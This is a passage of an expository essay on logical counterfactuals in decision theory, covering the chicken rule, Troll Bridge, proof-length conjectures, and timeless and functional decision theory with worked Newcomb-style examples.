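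An agent can also use the chicken rule without an oracle. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) has the agent apply the rule only to proofs it finds within a set number of steps. Suppose the genuine proofs about payoffs have length at most L. A spurious proof no longer than L could be combined with a genuine one to prove that the agent doesn't take the action, and the combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2L. If the rule covers proofs of that length and the logic is sound, no spurious proof is short enough to mislead the agent. However, the programmer must know L in advance, and a reader pointed out that changing the limit changes the agent's code, which might also change L.

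In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev lets the agent set its own limit on proof length. The agent searches until it has proved a payoff for every action, and notes the length L its search has reached. It then looks for proofs of length up to 10^L that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action the proof rules out; otherwise it takes the action with the highest payoff.

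Suppose the agent has found a spurious proof about the ten that is 1,000 symbols long, and the genuine proof is 5,000 symbols long. Together they prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, in little more than 6,000 symbols. That is far below the limit of 10^1000, so the agent would find this proof and take the ten, contradicting the proof. A sound logic therefore can't contain the spurious proof. The agent can still fail if the genuine proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. Whether it chooses well also depends on how the programmer wrote U, so an equivalent program with harder proofs might make it choose badly. And although this agent needs no oracle, a search up to 10^L is far beyond any real computer.

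### A scan that reveals the choice

The chicken rule responds to proofs about what the agent will choose. Chris Leong objects that the same contradiction could arise from proofs about something that accompanies the choice. He imagines an agent that always pictures the number on the bill it is about to take and never pictures one at any other time. The agent will in fact take the five. From scans of its brain, we could probably prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving what it will choose. We could also prove that if it takes the ten, it will have pictured a 10. So in the imagined world where it takes the ten, it pictures both numbers, which contradicts the description of the agent. From that contradiction, we can prove any payoff for taking the ten.

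Leong's other example replaces the mental picture with a perfect predictor. From the scans and the predictor's design, we prove that it will forecast the five. But if the agent takes the ten, the predictor must have forecast the ten. The imagined world then contains two incompatible forecasts, and again we have proved nothing directly about the choice. Leong concludes that the rule is a hack that avoids one contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals.

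His examples don't defeat the 2011 agent. If PA proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that it would picture a 10 if it took the ten, then one more step proves that it doesn't take the ten. Because the oracle reports everything that PA proves, the agent's opening check would find this result, and the agent would take the ten, contrary to the proof. So a sound logic can't prove both facts about the picture, and the same reasoning applies to the forecast. An agent with limited time could miss the extra step if its check stopped too soon, but Nesov's allowance of slightly more than 2L is enough to include it.

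The objection is stronger if the scan is an observation that the agent adds to its beliefs. If the agent uses the observation to work out payoffs but not when it applies the rule, the rule doesn't prevent Leong's contradiction. If it uses the observation for both, it does the opposite of whatever the scan implies, so nobody can show it an accurate scan of its own choice. If it is only 99 percent sure of the scan, it has no proof for the rule to act on, and when it imagines taking the ten, it may just imagine that the scanner is faulty.

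The rule is also dangerous for an agent with false beliefs. Suppose the agent could burn both bills, and one mistaken axiom implies that it won't. If it follows the rule, it will then burn them. The lemmas exclude this case by assuming a sound logic, but a real agent that learns about itself from scans and records has no guarantee that its logic is sound.

Leong also seems right that the rule doesn't explain counterfactuals, although Nesov offers part of an explanation. Nesov suggests that an agent controls an event when it can't predict the event outright but can predict it given each of its own choices. In Newcomb's problem, the 2011 agent can't prove whether the opaque box is full, but it can prove that the box is full if the agent takes only that box and empty if the agent takes both.

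Nesov tried to extend this idea to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, the agent can simulate the predictor and learn its forecast. It seems that the agent would then take both boxes whatever the forecast was, so the predictor has to forecast this and leave the opaque box empty. Nesov proposed that the agent take both boxes if it proves, early in its reasoning, that the predictor forecasts one box. The predictor forecasts one box only if it can prove that the agent will take one. If the logic is sound, the agent then can't find an early proof that the forecast is one box, although it might still prove that this is the forecast *if* it takes one box. Nesov left open the problem of showing that the agent would then take one box and the predictor would foresee it.

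Wei Dai asked how the agent was supposed to know which parts of the world to make unpredictable in this way. Nesov answered that it might be a good idea to make all sorts of facts unpredictable, as long as the agent could still predict them by making an assumption about its own choice.

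## Troll Bridge: when acting would show that the agent's logic is unsound

The chicken rule stops a sound logic from proving that an agent won't take an action. But the agent can then imagine an action it will reject only by imagining that its logic has failed. In Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), this leads an agent to stay off a safe bridge because it has proved that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks the story may be Benson-Tilsen's.

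An agent wants to get across a stream. It can wade, or it can use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, the dumb reason is an inconsistent logic, so the troll acts only if PA proves a contradiction. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up −10:

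```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent:  return -10
    if A() = cross:                         return 10
    else:                                   return 0
```

PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. A program consisting of the single line "return cross" gets 10.

The agent is of the kind that got the ten-dollar bill by looking for the best payoff it could prove:

```
A():
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10":  return cross
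    if PA proves "if A() = wade then U() = 10":   return wade
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 0":   return cross
    if PA proves "if A() = wade then U() = 0":    return wade
    else:                                         return wade
```

### The proof that the bridge blows up

Let X be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that A crosses.
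3. Then PA proves that crossing brings 10, or that it brings 0 (from A's code).
4. Both conflict with X, so PA proves that A does not cross.
5. PA therefore proves every conditional that begins "if A() = cross", including the one with 10. This makes A's first check succeed. PA can verify that it succeeds, so PA also proves that A crosses.
6. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U returns −10.
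7. So if PA proves X, then X is true.
8. PA can carry out lines 1 to 7, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.

If PA also proved that crossing brings 10, or that crossing brings 0, PA would be inconsistent, for the reasons in lines 4 and 5. Since PA is consistent, A finds neither proof. A does find a proof that wading brings 0, so it wades.

Demski's version applies Löb's theorem after assuming that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that the theorem can't in general be used inside an assumption. The order of steps above avoids this problem because lines 1 to 7 establish "if PA proves X, then X" with no assumptions remaining. The argument is easy to get wrong in other ways. *pitfalls with proofs*, a 2022 retelling in plain language, needed a correction to its explanation of this step, and its author had to deny assuming that whatever is provable is true. The derivation needs that principle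 only for X, where it follows from the code of the two programs.

The reader who questioned this use of Löb's theorem had first objected that line 3 depends on the last line of A's code. If A crossed by default, it could cross without proving anything about crossing. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. He also thought the troll could be changed to blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, though he hadn't checked the new proof in detail.

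### What the agent infers from crossing

Demski objects that the agent is certain, when it ought to be unsure, that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across the bridge. He doesn't object to the wading, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

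Drescher's agent supposes that it takes A6 and, because it trusts its own procedure, concludes that A6 must be good. The agent at the bridge supposes that it crosses and concludes that its own logic must be unsound. Both agents treat a supposed action as evidence about the procedure that produced it, as if they had learned that someone had actually acted. Self-doubt partly remedied Drescher's inference, but it causes the problem at the bridge, because the payoff for crossing depends on whether the agent's logic has failed.

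*Troll Bridge* compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, just as the agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of inconsistency. Demski takes this to suggest that proof-based agents are evidential agents of a sort, since they evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

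### Second best out of three

Benja Fallenstein had already found a simpler problem with the same defect. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it yields 0. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, then the agent doesn't take it. An agent that takes action 1 therefore always gets 10, so action 1 is clearly better.

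The agent again looks for the best provable payoff, checking 10, then 5, then 0, and trying action 1 before action 2 for each. Let Y be "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", and suppose that PA proves Y. The search stops at "action 2 pays 5" at the latest, because PA proves that directly from the payoff rule. So if the agent takes action 1, PA must have proved that action 1 pays 10 or that it pays 5. Together with Y, either statement implies that the agent doesn't take action 1, so PA would prove that too. Action 1 pays 0 exactly when PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. So if Y is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves Y. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

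This derivation is shorter than the one for the bridge because the penalty applies as soon as PA proves that the agent won't take the action, so there is no need to show that PA is inconsistent.

The agent in Fallenstein's problem could have done better just by taking action 1, so the fact that every agent does badly at something doesn't excuse it. For any agent, we can write a problem that runs a copy of it and punishes whoever makes the same choice as the copy. But an agent facing that problem couldn't have done better by choosing differently, since the copy would have chosen differently too.

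Missing proofs don't explain the agent's bad choice in the three-outcome problem. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, so the agent appears fully informed, and an observer who used the same method to judge its choice would conclude that it had chosen well. Suppose instead that a problem rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. PA then proves no payoff for either action, and the agent falls back on its default. It may choose badly, but the missing proofs at least show that something is wrong.

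The derivation doesn't work for an agent that uses a logic stronger than PA, but one can rewrite the problem so that the penalty depends on what that logic proves.

### Short proofs and genuine consequences

If spurious conditionals tend to be harder to prove than genuine ones, proof length could distinguish them. Some years before *Troll Bridge*, Garrabrant conjectured at a MIRI workshop that Q is a genuine counterfactual consequence of P if the shortest proof of "if P then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P then not Q".

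In Newcomb's problem, for example, "the opaque box is empty" should be a genuine consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one. We can prove it from how the predictor treats two-boxers. To prove that the box would be full if the agent took both, we would have to show that the agent doesn't take both, which usually means working through its whole decision.

Garrabrant offered this as a sufficient condition and deliberately left "much shorter" vague so that a single clear case could refute it. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false. After failing many times to find a counterexample, they began calling it "the Trolljecture".

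Eisenstat then found one, whose version with limited proof length appeared earlier as a case where the spurious proof is the short one. In the unlimited version, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 pays 5. (Subtracting 5 from each payoff and doubling the result gives the payoffs at the bridge.) The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes action 2. PA can prove that action 1 would pay 0:

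1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0.
2. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
3. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves that action 1 would pay 10.
4. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
5. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
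6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 2.

So if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. PA can't also prove that action 1 would yield 10, because by lines 4 to 6 a proof of that would make PA inconsistent. Only the first conditional has a proof, so the difference in proof length is as large as it could be. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it really would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

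*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues that distrusting our intuitions about impossible worlds wouldn't justify the conjecture's answer. Someone who distrusted them would divide their confidence between 10 and 0, but the conjecture gives 0 with certainty. The post attributes this answer to the backward reasoning in line 3. Surgery on a causal graph would delete the link from the search to the action, but the post concludes that logic still lacks a good equivalent.

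Eisenstat also considered whether counterfactuals might be relative to what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent, but PA can't prove it. This difference would explain PA being unable to prove what happens if the agent takes action 1, but PA does prove an answer, and it seems to be the wrong one.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to rescue the conjecture by adding what we know to the premises. It assumes that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1, although these assumptions contradict each other. It then scores each statement by comparing the lengths of its shortest proof and shortest disproof. "The agent gets 10" has a very short proof, which only applies the two assumptions to the payoff rule. The proof that the agent gets 0 uses Gödel's theorem and is longer. The method therefore gives the right answer here, but Eisenstat also found a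 counterexample to the revived conjecture.

Even without that counterexample, the method would have had trouble when a contradiction could be proved in a few steps. Mathematicians can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, and the method can handle this case too, because the theorem's proof is very long. But mathematicians also reasoned sensibly for years from the axioms of naive set theory before they noticed that a contradiction followed in a few lines. A contradiction that short gives every statement both a short proof and a short disproof, so no score can get close to 0 or 1.

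A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, uses proof length in assigning numbers to statements about impossible worlds. This gives questions about those worlds well-defined answers, but the answers can still be wrong. According to Demski, Troll Bridge was invented as an argument against counterfactuals based on proof length.

### An agent that can take risks

An agent that acts only on proofs can be excused for wading because it has no way to accept a small risk, but an agent that uses probabilities can accept one. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent that uses probabilities and is certain of everything its logic proves. If it assigns probability zero to crossing or to wading, it takes that action, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and wades if they are equal. This time the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses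 because it assigned crossing probability zero.

Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. If it crosses anyway, only the zero-probability clause can have made it do so, and the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if the claim is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem the claim is provable. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and wades.

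Compare what an ordinary gambler would do. If there were a 1 percent chance of crossing for the bad reason, crossing would be worth:

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8

The gambler would cross, but the agent would wade even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit, because the proof works for any loss, however small. The agent treats the explosion as certain if it crosses, not as a risk, so it isn't wading out of caution.

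A reader doubted that this applies to an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent can find only finitely many proofs, and the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover a system that weak. Demski answered that a version of the theorem for limited searches is enough, given some further assumptions. He accepted that a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the proof that stops the agent from crossing.

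Having the agent cross at random now and then, so that it can see the bridge holds, does not help. Random choice is hardly a good reason to cross, so Demski lets the troll punish that too, and a similar proof still works. He reports an especially frustrating result for agents based on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market where simulated traders bet on them. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, then find the proof and stop.

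All these agents rely on some form of the chicken rule or random exploration. Demski thinks abandoning the rule because of Troll Bridge would be too drastic, since that would again allow the spurious proofs the rule was meant to exclude, and these are much more common than trolls.

### Whether refusing is a mistake

Gurkenglas thought the agent's reasoning looked sane when written out in English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. So the bridge would blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

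Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. She concludes that she would bungle them, so she leaves the queen where it is. Demski thought she should work out where the move leads before deciding what sort of player would make it.

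Gurkenglas wasn't persuaded. He argued that a player whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably take a strange-looking move as a sign of a bad day, and avoid positions that need careful play. Demski conceded this, but still thought it was wrong to expect bad play after a move if the only thing wrong with the move was the bad play expected to follow it. He came to think that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be sane by this standard, but that the probabilistic agent's clearly wasn't, because its only reason to think that crossing is foolish is the circular argument.

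Another reader defended the agent by saying that it controls the consistency of PA in the same way everything else does. If a rolling ball both stopped and kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent too. Demski answered that an agent using PA can rule out the ball doing both without knowing that PA is consistent. He did not directly object to the idea that an agent could make PA inconsistent by doing what PA proves it won't do. But he found it absurd to be sure the bridge would collapse merely because one was sure of it, and he noted that agents that think this way do badly.

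The most helpful comment in the discussion distinguished the agent's point of view from a spectator's. A spectator who has read the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent, however, is still deciding whether to step onto the bridge and hasn't seen anyone do so. This is again the difference between learning something and supposing it, and it explains why both sides can find the reasoning natural.

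### Whether the problem is fair

Some supporters of proof-based agents accept that the agent does badly but attribute the result to the troll. They argue that if the agent's reasoning is sound, a problem that penalizes it for reasoning that way is unfair.

A bridge can be unfair. For example, an agent might learn from rewards and do no logical reasoning, and a troll might punish it whenever it crosses as an experiment. If the agent starts out pessimistic about the bridge, every experiment confirms its pessimism, but if it starts out optimistic, it keeps crossing. The troll could also punish anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings, in which case no agent could ever build up a record and all would fail. Demski sees nothing wrong with these agents, since it makes sense to avoid a bridge that has blown up every time.

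*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) turns this into two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever it believed at the start, and it must still seem that the agent could cross safely. The version in which the troll only punishes experiments fails the first test, because an agent that starts out optimistic gets across. The version in which the troll demands a record passes the first test but fails the second.

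A common standard of fairness is that the payoff should depend only on what an agent does, not on how it decides. The purely logical version meets this standard because PA is consistent, so every program that crosses gets 10 and every program that wades gets 0. An agent with the consistency of PA as an extra axiom would prove that crossing brings 10, and would cross. To stop it, the troll would have to check the consistency of this stronger logic instead. The probabilistic version is easier to call unfair, because the troll looks at which clause of the program led the agent to cross. Even there, an agent with a sound logic need never use the clause that sets off the troll.

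One reader suggested a version in which the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent expects a good result from crossing even though a bad result is provable. Demski replied that this troll would punish anyone whose suppositions differ from what is provable. No agent should cross that bridge, so the dilemma disappears.

### Proposals for getting across

An agent can cross if it doesn't fully believe what it can prove. In ordinary logical induction, once a proof that the bridge blows up appears, traders can make a sure profit by betting on the explosion until the agent believes it will happen. One variant limits how many bets a trader can make. The agent might then see the proof, disbelieve it, and cross for a good reason, in which case the bridge would hold. Since a proof of the explosion would no longer guarantee the explosion, Löb's theorem can't be used to prove it. The proof never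 appears, and the agent crosses.

Demski finds this interesting but unprincipled. An agent is harder to exploit with bets when its beliefs follow logic more closely, so there is always a reason to bring them closer. If they get close enough, the agent stops crossing the bridge.

A reader proposed that the agent stop thinking about the bridge before it reached the fatal proof, or return to its earlier beliefs if it had already reached it. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent may find it before it has thought enough to know that it should stop. An agent that goes back must also remember something about why it did so, and may work out from this what it was trying to forget.

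His own proposal lets the agent keep all its logical beliefs but computes its counterfactual expectations separately. Suppose that the agent's counterfactual expectation is 10 for crossing and 0 for wading, and that a proof of −10 for crossing would not change these figures. Now try the derivation again:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It may have crossed because its counterfactual expectation for crossing was 10.
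4. That is a good reason, so the troll may leave the bridge alone.

The explosion no longer follows from the argument, so Löb's theorem doesn't yield a proof of it. The agent crosses and gets the 10 it expected.

If counterfactual expectations needn't follow proofs, something else has to constrain them. For some time, Eisenstat favored a permissive theory, which requires only that they be correct for the action the agent actually takes. Demski argues that this is too weak, because a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He wants the two to agree in every situation that actually arises, but allows them to differ within hypothetical ones. They do agree at the bridge, because there is no proof of the explosion that would lower the conditional expectation.

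The reader who had proposed the broader troll worried about an agent that could ignore a proof about its own action. Demski replied that an agent must be able to do this to cross, since the troll will deter any agent whose expectations always follow its proofs. He would have the agent learn its counterfactuals from experience, so that a long run of safe crossings would outweigh a proof. But in 2021 he had not yet constructed a theory that did all this. The problem was still unsolved in 2026, when a comment on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* listed logical counterfactuals among the main things functional decision theory still lacks.

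Demski thinks a learning algorithm that isn't required to believe what it can prove might well handle the bridge, by discarding any hypothesis that does badly there. But he expects a capable learner to develop logical reasoning internally, even if nobody can see this in the algorithm that trained it. We would still want to know how that reasoning gets the learner across the bridge.

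## Cutting the decision loose from its causes: timeless and functional decision theory

The agent at the troll's bridge and Drescher's agent both reason backward, from an action to whatever must have produced it. A standard operation on causal graphs prevents this inference. In 2009 Yudkowsky proposed applying it to the agent's own decision and called the result timeless decision theory. Functional decision theory is its later form. Both theories give the right answer about A6 if they are given a graph of what depends on the decision.

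### Surgery on a wet sidewalk

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) introduces the operation with the example of a slippery sidewalk. The season affects the chance of rain and whether the sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Suppose that in summer it rains on 20 percent of days and the sprinkler independently runs on 30 percent, and that nothing else wets the sidewalk.

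Someone who sees a wet sidewalk learns something about the weather. The sidewalk is wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 percent of days, so:

P(rain | wet) = 0.20 / 0.44 ≈ 0.45

Someone who empties a bucket over the sidewalk learns nothing about the weather. To work out what follows from the bucket, we perform surgery on the graph:

1. Delete the arrows from rain and the sprinkler to "wet", along with the rule that computes wetness from them.
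2. Set "wet" to true by hand.
3. Recompute whatever lies downstream, which here is only the slipperiness.
4. Leave everything else alone, so that the chance of rain stays at 20 percent.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this method, marks the difference between learning and supposing with the word "do", as in P(rain | do(wet)) = 0.20. The method lets a program calculate that difference.

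### A6 without the comparison

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky performs surgery on the output of the computation that makes the decision. The agent takes the action A with the highest value of:

sum over outcomes O of: Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

The symbol □→ means "if the first were true, the second would be true", and the agent calculates the probability of such a statement by surgery on its graph. "This computation" refers to the formula itself, so the graph includes the agent's own decision procedure.

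In Drescher's example, one rule determines the agent's output by returning the action with the highest value. To evaluate A6, the agent deletes that rule, sets the output to A6 and recomputes everything that depends on it. Its body takes A6, and the payoff rule gives 6. The same steps for A7 give 7, so the agent takes A7.

Drescher's inference needed the premise "I choose an action only if no available action is worth more", which describes the rule that the agent has just deleted. In the imagined world, nothing connects the choice of A6 with A6 having scored highest, so the agent can't infer that A6 is worth at least 7. It avoids this inference without having to doubt or forget that it maximizes.

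Surgery also helps the pedestrian who hasn't looked at the traffic yet. Once she deletes the arrow from the traffic to her decision, supposing that she crosses doesn't change her beliefs about the road. The probability of a safe crossing stays at one half, so crossing scores −24.5 and she waits. In the cosmic-ray example, the agent deletes the arrow from the damaged hardware to its action, so it no longer subtracts a repair bill from the ten dollars.

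All of this would work equally well if the agent cut its physical action loose from its causes, as causal decision theory recommends. Yudkowsky instead cuts loose the output of the computation that produces the action, because the same computation can run in more than one place.

### One multiplication on two calculators

His argument starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected them transistor by transistor but have not done the multiplication yourself. A trustworthy source tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think both are equally likely.

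In an ordinary causal graph, the calculators have a common cause, the factory that made them. But you have already inspected both machines, and once you know the state of every common cause, the rules of causal graphs make your remaining uncertainties independent. The graph then gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168, which is far too high. At that probability, a bet paying $100 on this outcome would be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

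To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each screen. You can't observe this node directly, but you can learn its value from one screen and so predict what the other will show. The node represents the reasoner's uncertainty about a calculation, not a physical cause, but this uncertainty behaves much like uncertainty about a common cause.

A decision procedure that runs in two places needs the same treatment. Someone who has read the agent's code and the predictor's copy of it, but hasn't worked out what they return, expects both to return the same thing. The graph therefore needs a node for the computation's output, with arrows to the agent's action and to the prediction. Yudkowsky adds that nobody should imagine a world in which one computation visibly gives two results. A causal agent imagines such a world when it varies its own action but holds the prediction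 fixed.

The argument is most convincing for an agent that hasn't finished deciding. An agent that has already worked out what it will return has no uncertainty left for the node to represent. It can still set the node to another value, but the bets on the calculators no longer justify including the node.

### Newcomb's problem with the extra node

With the new node, the graph for Newcomb's problem looks like this:

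```
                    +--> prediction --> opaque box --+
output of program --+                                +--> payoff
                    +--> action ---------------------+
```

Suppose again that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. A causal agent that knows it will take both boxes believes there is a 1 percent chance that the opaque box is full. When it imagines taking one box, it cuts the graph at "action", so the chance stays at 1 percent. A timeless agent cuts at "output", so the prediction changes too and the chance rises to 99 percent.

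| | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Timeless agent | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | $11,000 |

The agents agree about what both boxes are worth. They disagree only about one-boxing, which the causal agent never tries.

An evidential agent gets the same figures as the timeless agent by conditioning on each action, but once it is certain of its choice, the calculation for any other action gives 0/0. Surgery sets the node directly, so the timeless agent can still evaluate actions it is certain it won't take. When it knows it will take one box, it is 99 percent sure that the opaque box is full, yet it doesn't expect to gain another $1,000 by taking both. To evaluate that option, it has to imagine its program returning "both", and in that imagined world the box is probably empty.

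### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) restate the idea for philosophers in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function and say that physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. In their theory, an agent should imagine its function returning a different output, then change everything that depends on that output and nothing else.

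The word "only" separates the theory from evidential decision theory, as one of their blackmail cases shows. The agent hears a rumor that its house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumor is true. She then sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these holds: the house is clean and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent won't pay. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this.

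Given the letter, paying means that the house is clean and refusing means that it has termites. An evidential agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. A functional agent has an arrow from its output to the letter but none to the termites. If the chance of termites was 10 percent to begin with, its expected losses are:

- paying when the letter comes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900
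- refusing when it comes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

So it refuses. A readiness to pay affects when the letter arrives and has no effect on the termites.

The theory's recommendation is stranger when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. A functional agent has a separate node for what it returns on each observation, so when it sees a full box, it sets the node for "full". If it sets that node to "one box", its expected payoff is $990,010: 0.99 × $1,000,000, plus $10 for the rare cases when the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty and the agent takes both. If it sets the node to "both", the expected payoff is again $11,000. The agent therefore takes only the second box, even though it can see the million inside and could take the $1,000 as well.

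Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think this is irrational. They reply that agents who would take both boxes almost never see a full one. They also address the complaint that their agent imagines an empty box while looking at a full one, answering that a causal agent imagines impossible things too, such as a perfect predictor making a mistake. That is fair, although the causal agent's imagined world at least agrees with what the agent can see.

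### Who draws the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and return the agent's probabilities supposing that sentence holds. They don't know how to define this operator, so they assume the agent is given a finished graph showing how each logical fact affects everything else, and they perform ordinary surgery on that graph. They say that learning such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. We can test a causal graph by pouring water on the sidewalk and seeing whether it rains, but we can't change the answer to 678 × 987 to see how that affects what calculators display.

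The agent earns its million because the graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction, and the person who drew the graph put that arrow there. In 2009 Yudkowsky used an example of two calculators to answer the suggestion that he was simply assuming the answer he favored. The example makes a good case for a shared node, but it doesn't show how a program could find one, and Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't easily exhibit an algorithm that does.

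According to Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, such an algorithm would have to find the agent's program in a description of the world in terms of transistors, and separate the program from the hardware that runs it. It would also have to recognize the same program when it was written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. The paper's other attempt is the search for proofs about payoffs.

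Finding every copy would still not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. With an arrow from the agent's program to the opponent's action, the expected payoffs are:

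- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Without the arrow, the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. A program that drew arrows only to exact copies would leave out this arrow.

The second obstacle is specifying how a change in one logical fact affects others. If the agent's program returned a different output, this would obviously affect a program that calls it. It is less obvious what would happen to a program that never refers to the agent's program but usually returns the same output, or to someone who predicts the agent's choice from a rough model.

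Yudkowsky had discussed some of these cases in 2010. He recalls the story of the young Gauss, who found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. A predictor might take a similar shortcut, so two computations can be the same in the relevant sense without sharing their steps. Yudkowsky suggests that two statements that imply each other may as well share a node in the graph. For an unreliable predictor, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, because changing the agent would change the prediction but not vice versa. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and thinks such graphs are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

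The rule about mutual implication has the same weakness as the material conditional. If PA proves that a program returns 2 and also proves that 7 × 8 = 56, then it proves that each statement implies the other. If the statements shared a node, supposing that the program returned 1 would also mean supposing that 7 × 8 is not 56. The rule is safe only while the agent hasn't found the proofs, so the graph would get worse as the agent learned more mathematics. A better rule would count only implications that hold for the right reason, which is roughly what Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length was meant to capture.

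The node's position in the computation also matters. Leong's agent always pictures the number on the bill it is about to take. Suppose a predictor makes her forecast by scanning for this picture, which comes before the output. An agent that cuts at the output deletes the arrow from the picture to the output, so the forecast doesn't change with the decision, just as the termites don't. If the designer places the node before the picture, the forecast does change with the decision. The theory doesn't seem to determine which position is correct.

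### If every impossible supposition is trivially true

Philosophers have argued about counterpossibles for reasons unrelated to predictors. The closest-worlds account makes them all true, and some philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, accept this. He argues that it keeps the logic of counterfactuals simple, and that our contrary intuitions come from a rule of thumb that fails in impossible cases.

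If Williamson is right, the suppositions in functional decision theory can't be taken literally. Suppose an agent's function returns "both boxes", and the agent asks what it would get if the function returned "one box". The game has four conceivable payoffs: nothing, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. For each payoff, the sentence "if my function returned 'one box', I would get this" is true and has probability 1. An agent that multiplies each payoff by the probability of its sentence and adds the results values one box at $2,002,000, twice the most the game can pay.

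Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this because they regard the agent's imagined worlds as something like notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses and throws away, rather than as claims about how things would be. Someone who thinks all counterpossibles are true can still accept that some notes lead to better choices than others. But the agent then needs a standard other than truth for judging the notes, and the obvious candidate is how well agents do when they use them.

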